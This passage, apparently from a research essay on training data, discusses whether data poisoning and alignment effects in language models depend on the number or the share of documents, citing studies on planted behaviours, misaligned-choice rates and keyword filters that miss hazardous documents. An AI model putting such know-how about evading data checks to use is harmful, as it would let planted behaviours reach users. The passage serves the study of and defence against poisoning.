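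If so, a small experiment at a realistic share can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a collection contains 300 malicious documents, just enough to plant a behaviour. A 1 percent sample contains about three of them and will probably look safe, even though their share is the same. Equal-sized samples and small trial runs would miss the problem, as would any rule that ignores a dataset because it supplies only a tiny part of the mixture.

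We don't know whether this extends to broader tendencies. Tice and colleagues list it as an open question for alignment, and their late-training runs suggest that neither the number of documents nor their overall share of the training data is enough to predict the effect. Half a billion tokens of aligned documents made up about 0.09 percent of all training data, whether they were added during midtraining or at the end. The base models chose misaligned options 6.0 percent of the time with the midtraining documents and 0.9 percent with the late ones. The documents differed in timing and also in concentration, making up about 1 percent of the text in midtraining and half of it in the final stage. Ten times as many documents, spread over all of training, had a smaller effect than either.

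How well a filter has to work also depends on whether models learn from the number of relevant documents or from their share of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught about 98 percent of the relevant documents in a labelled test set. A filter that misses 2 percent lets through ten times as many documents when the corpus is ten times as large, although their share of the corpus stays the same. At 550 billion tokens, the documents the filter missed weren't enough to lift the models much above guessing when the answer options were hidden. If learning these facts depends on the number of documents, the same filter could fail on a corpus of many trillions of tokens.
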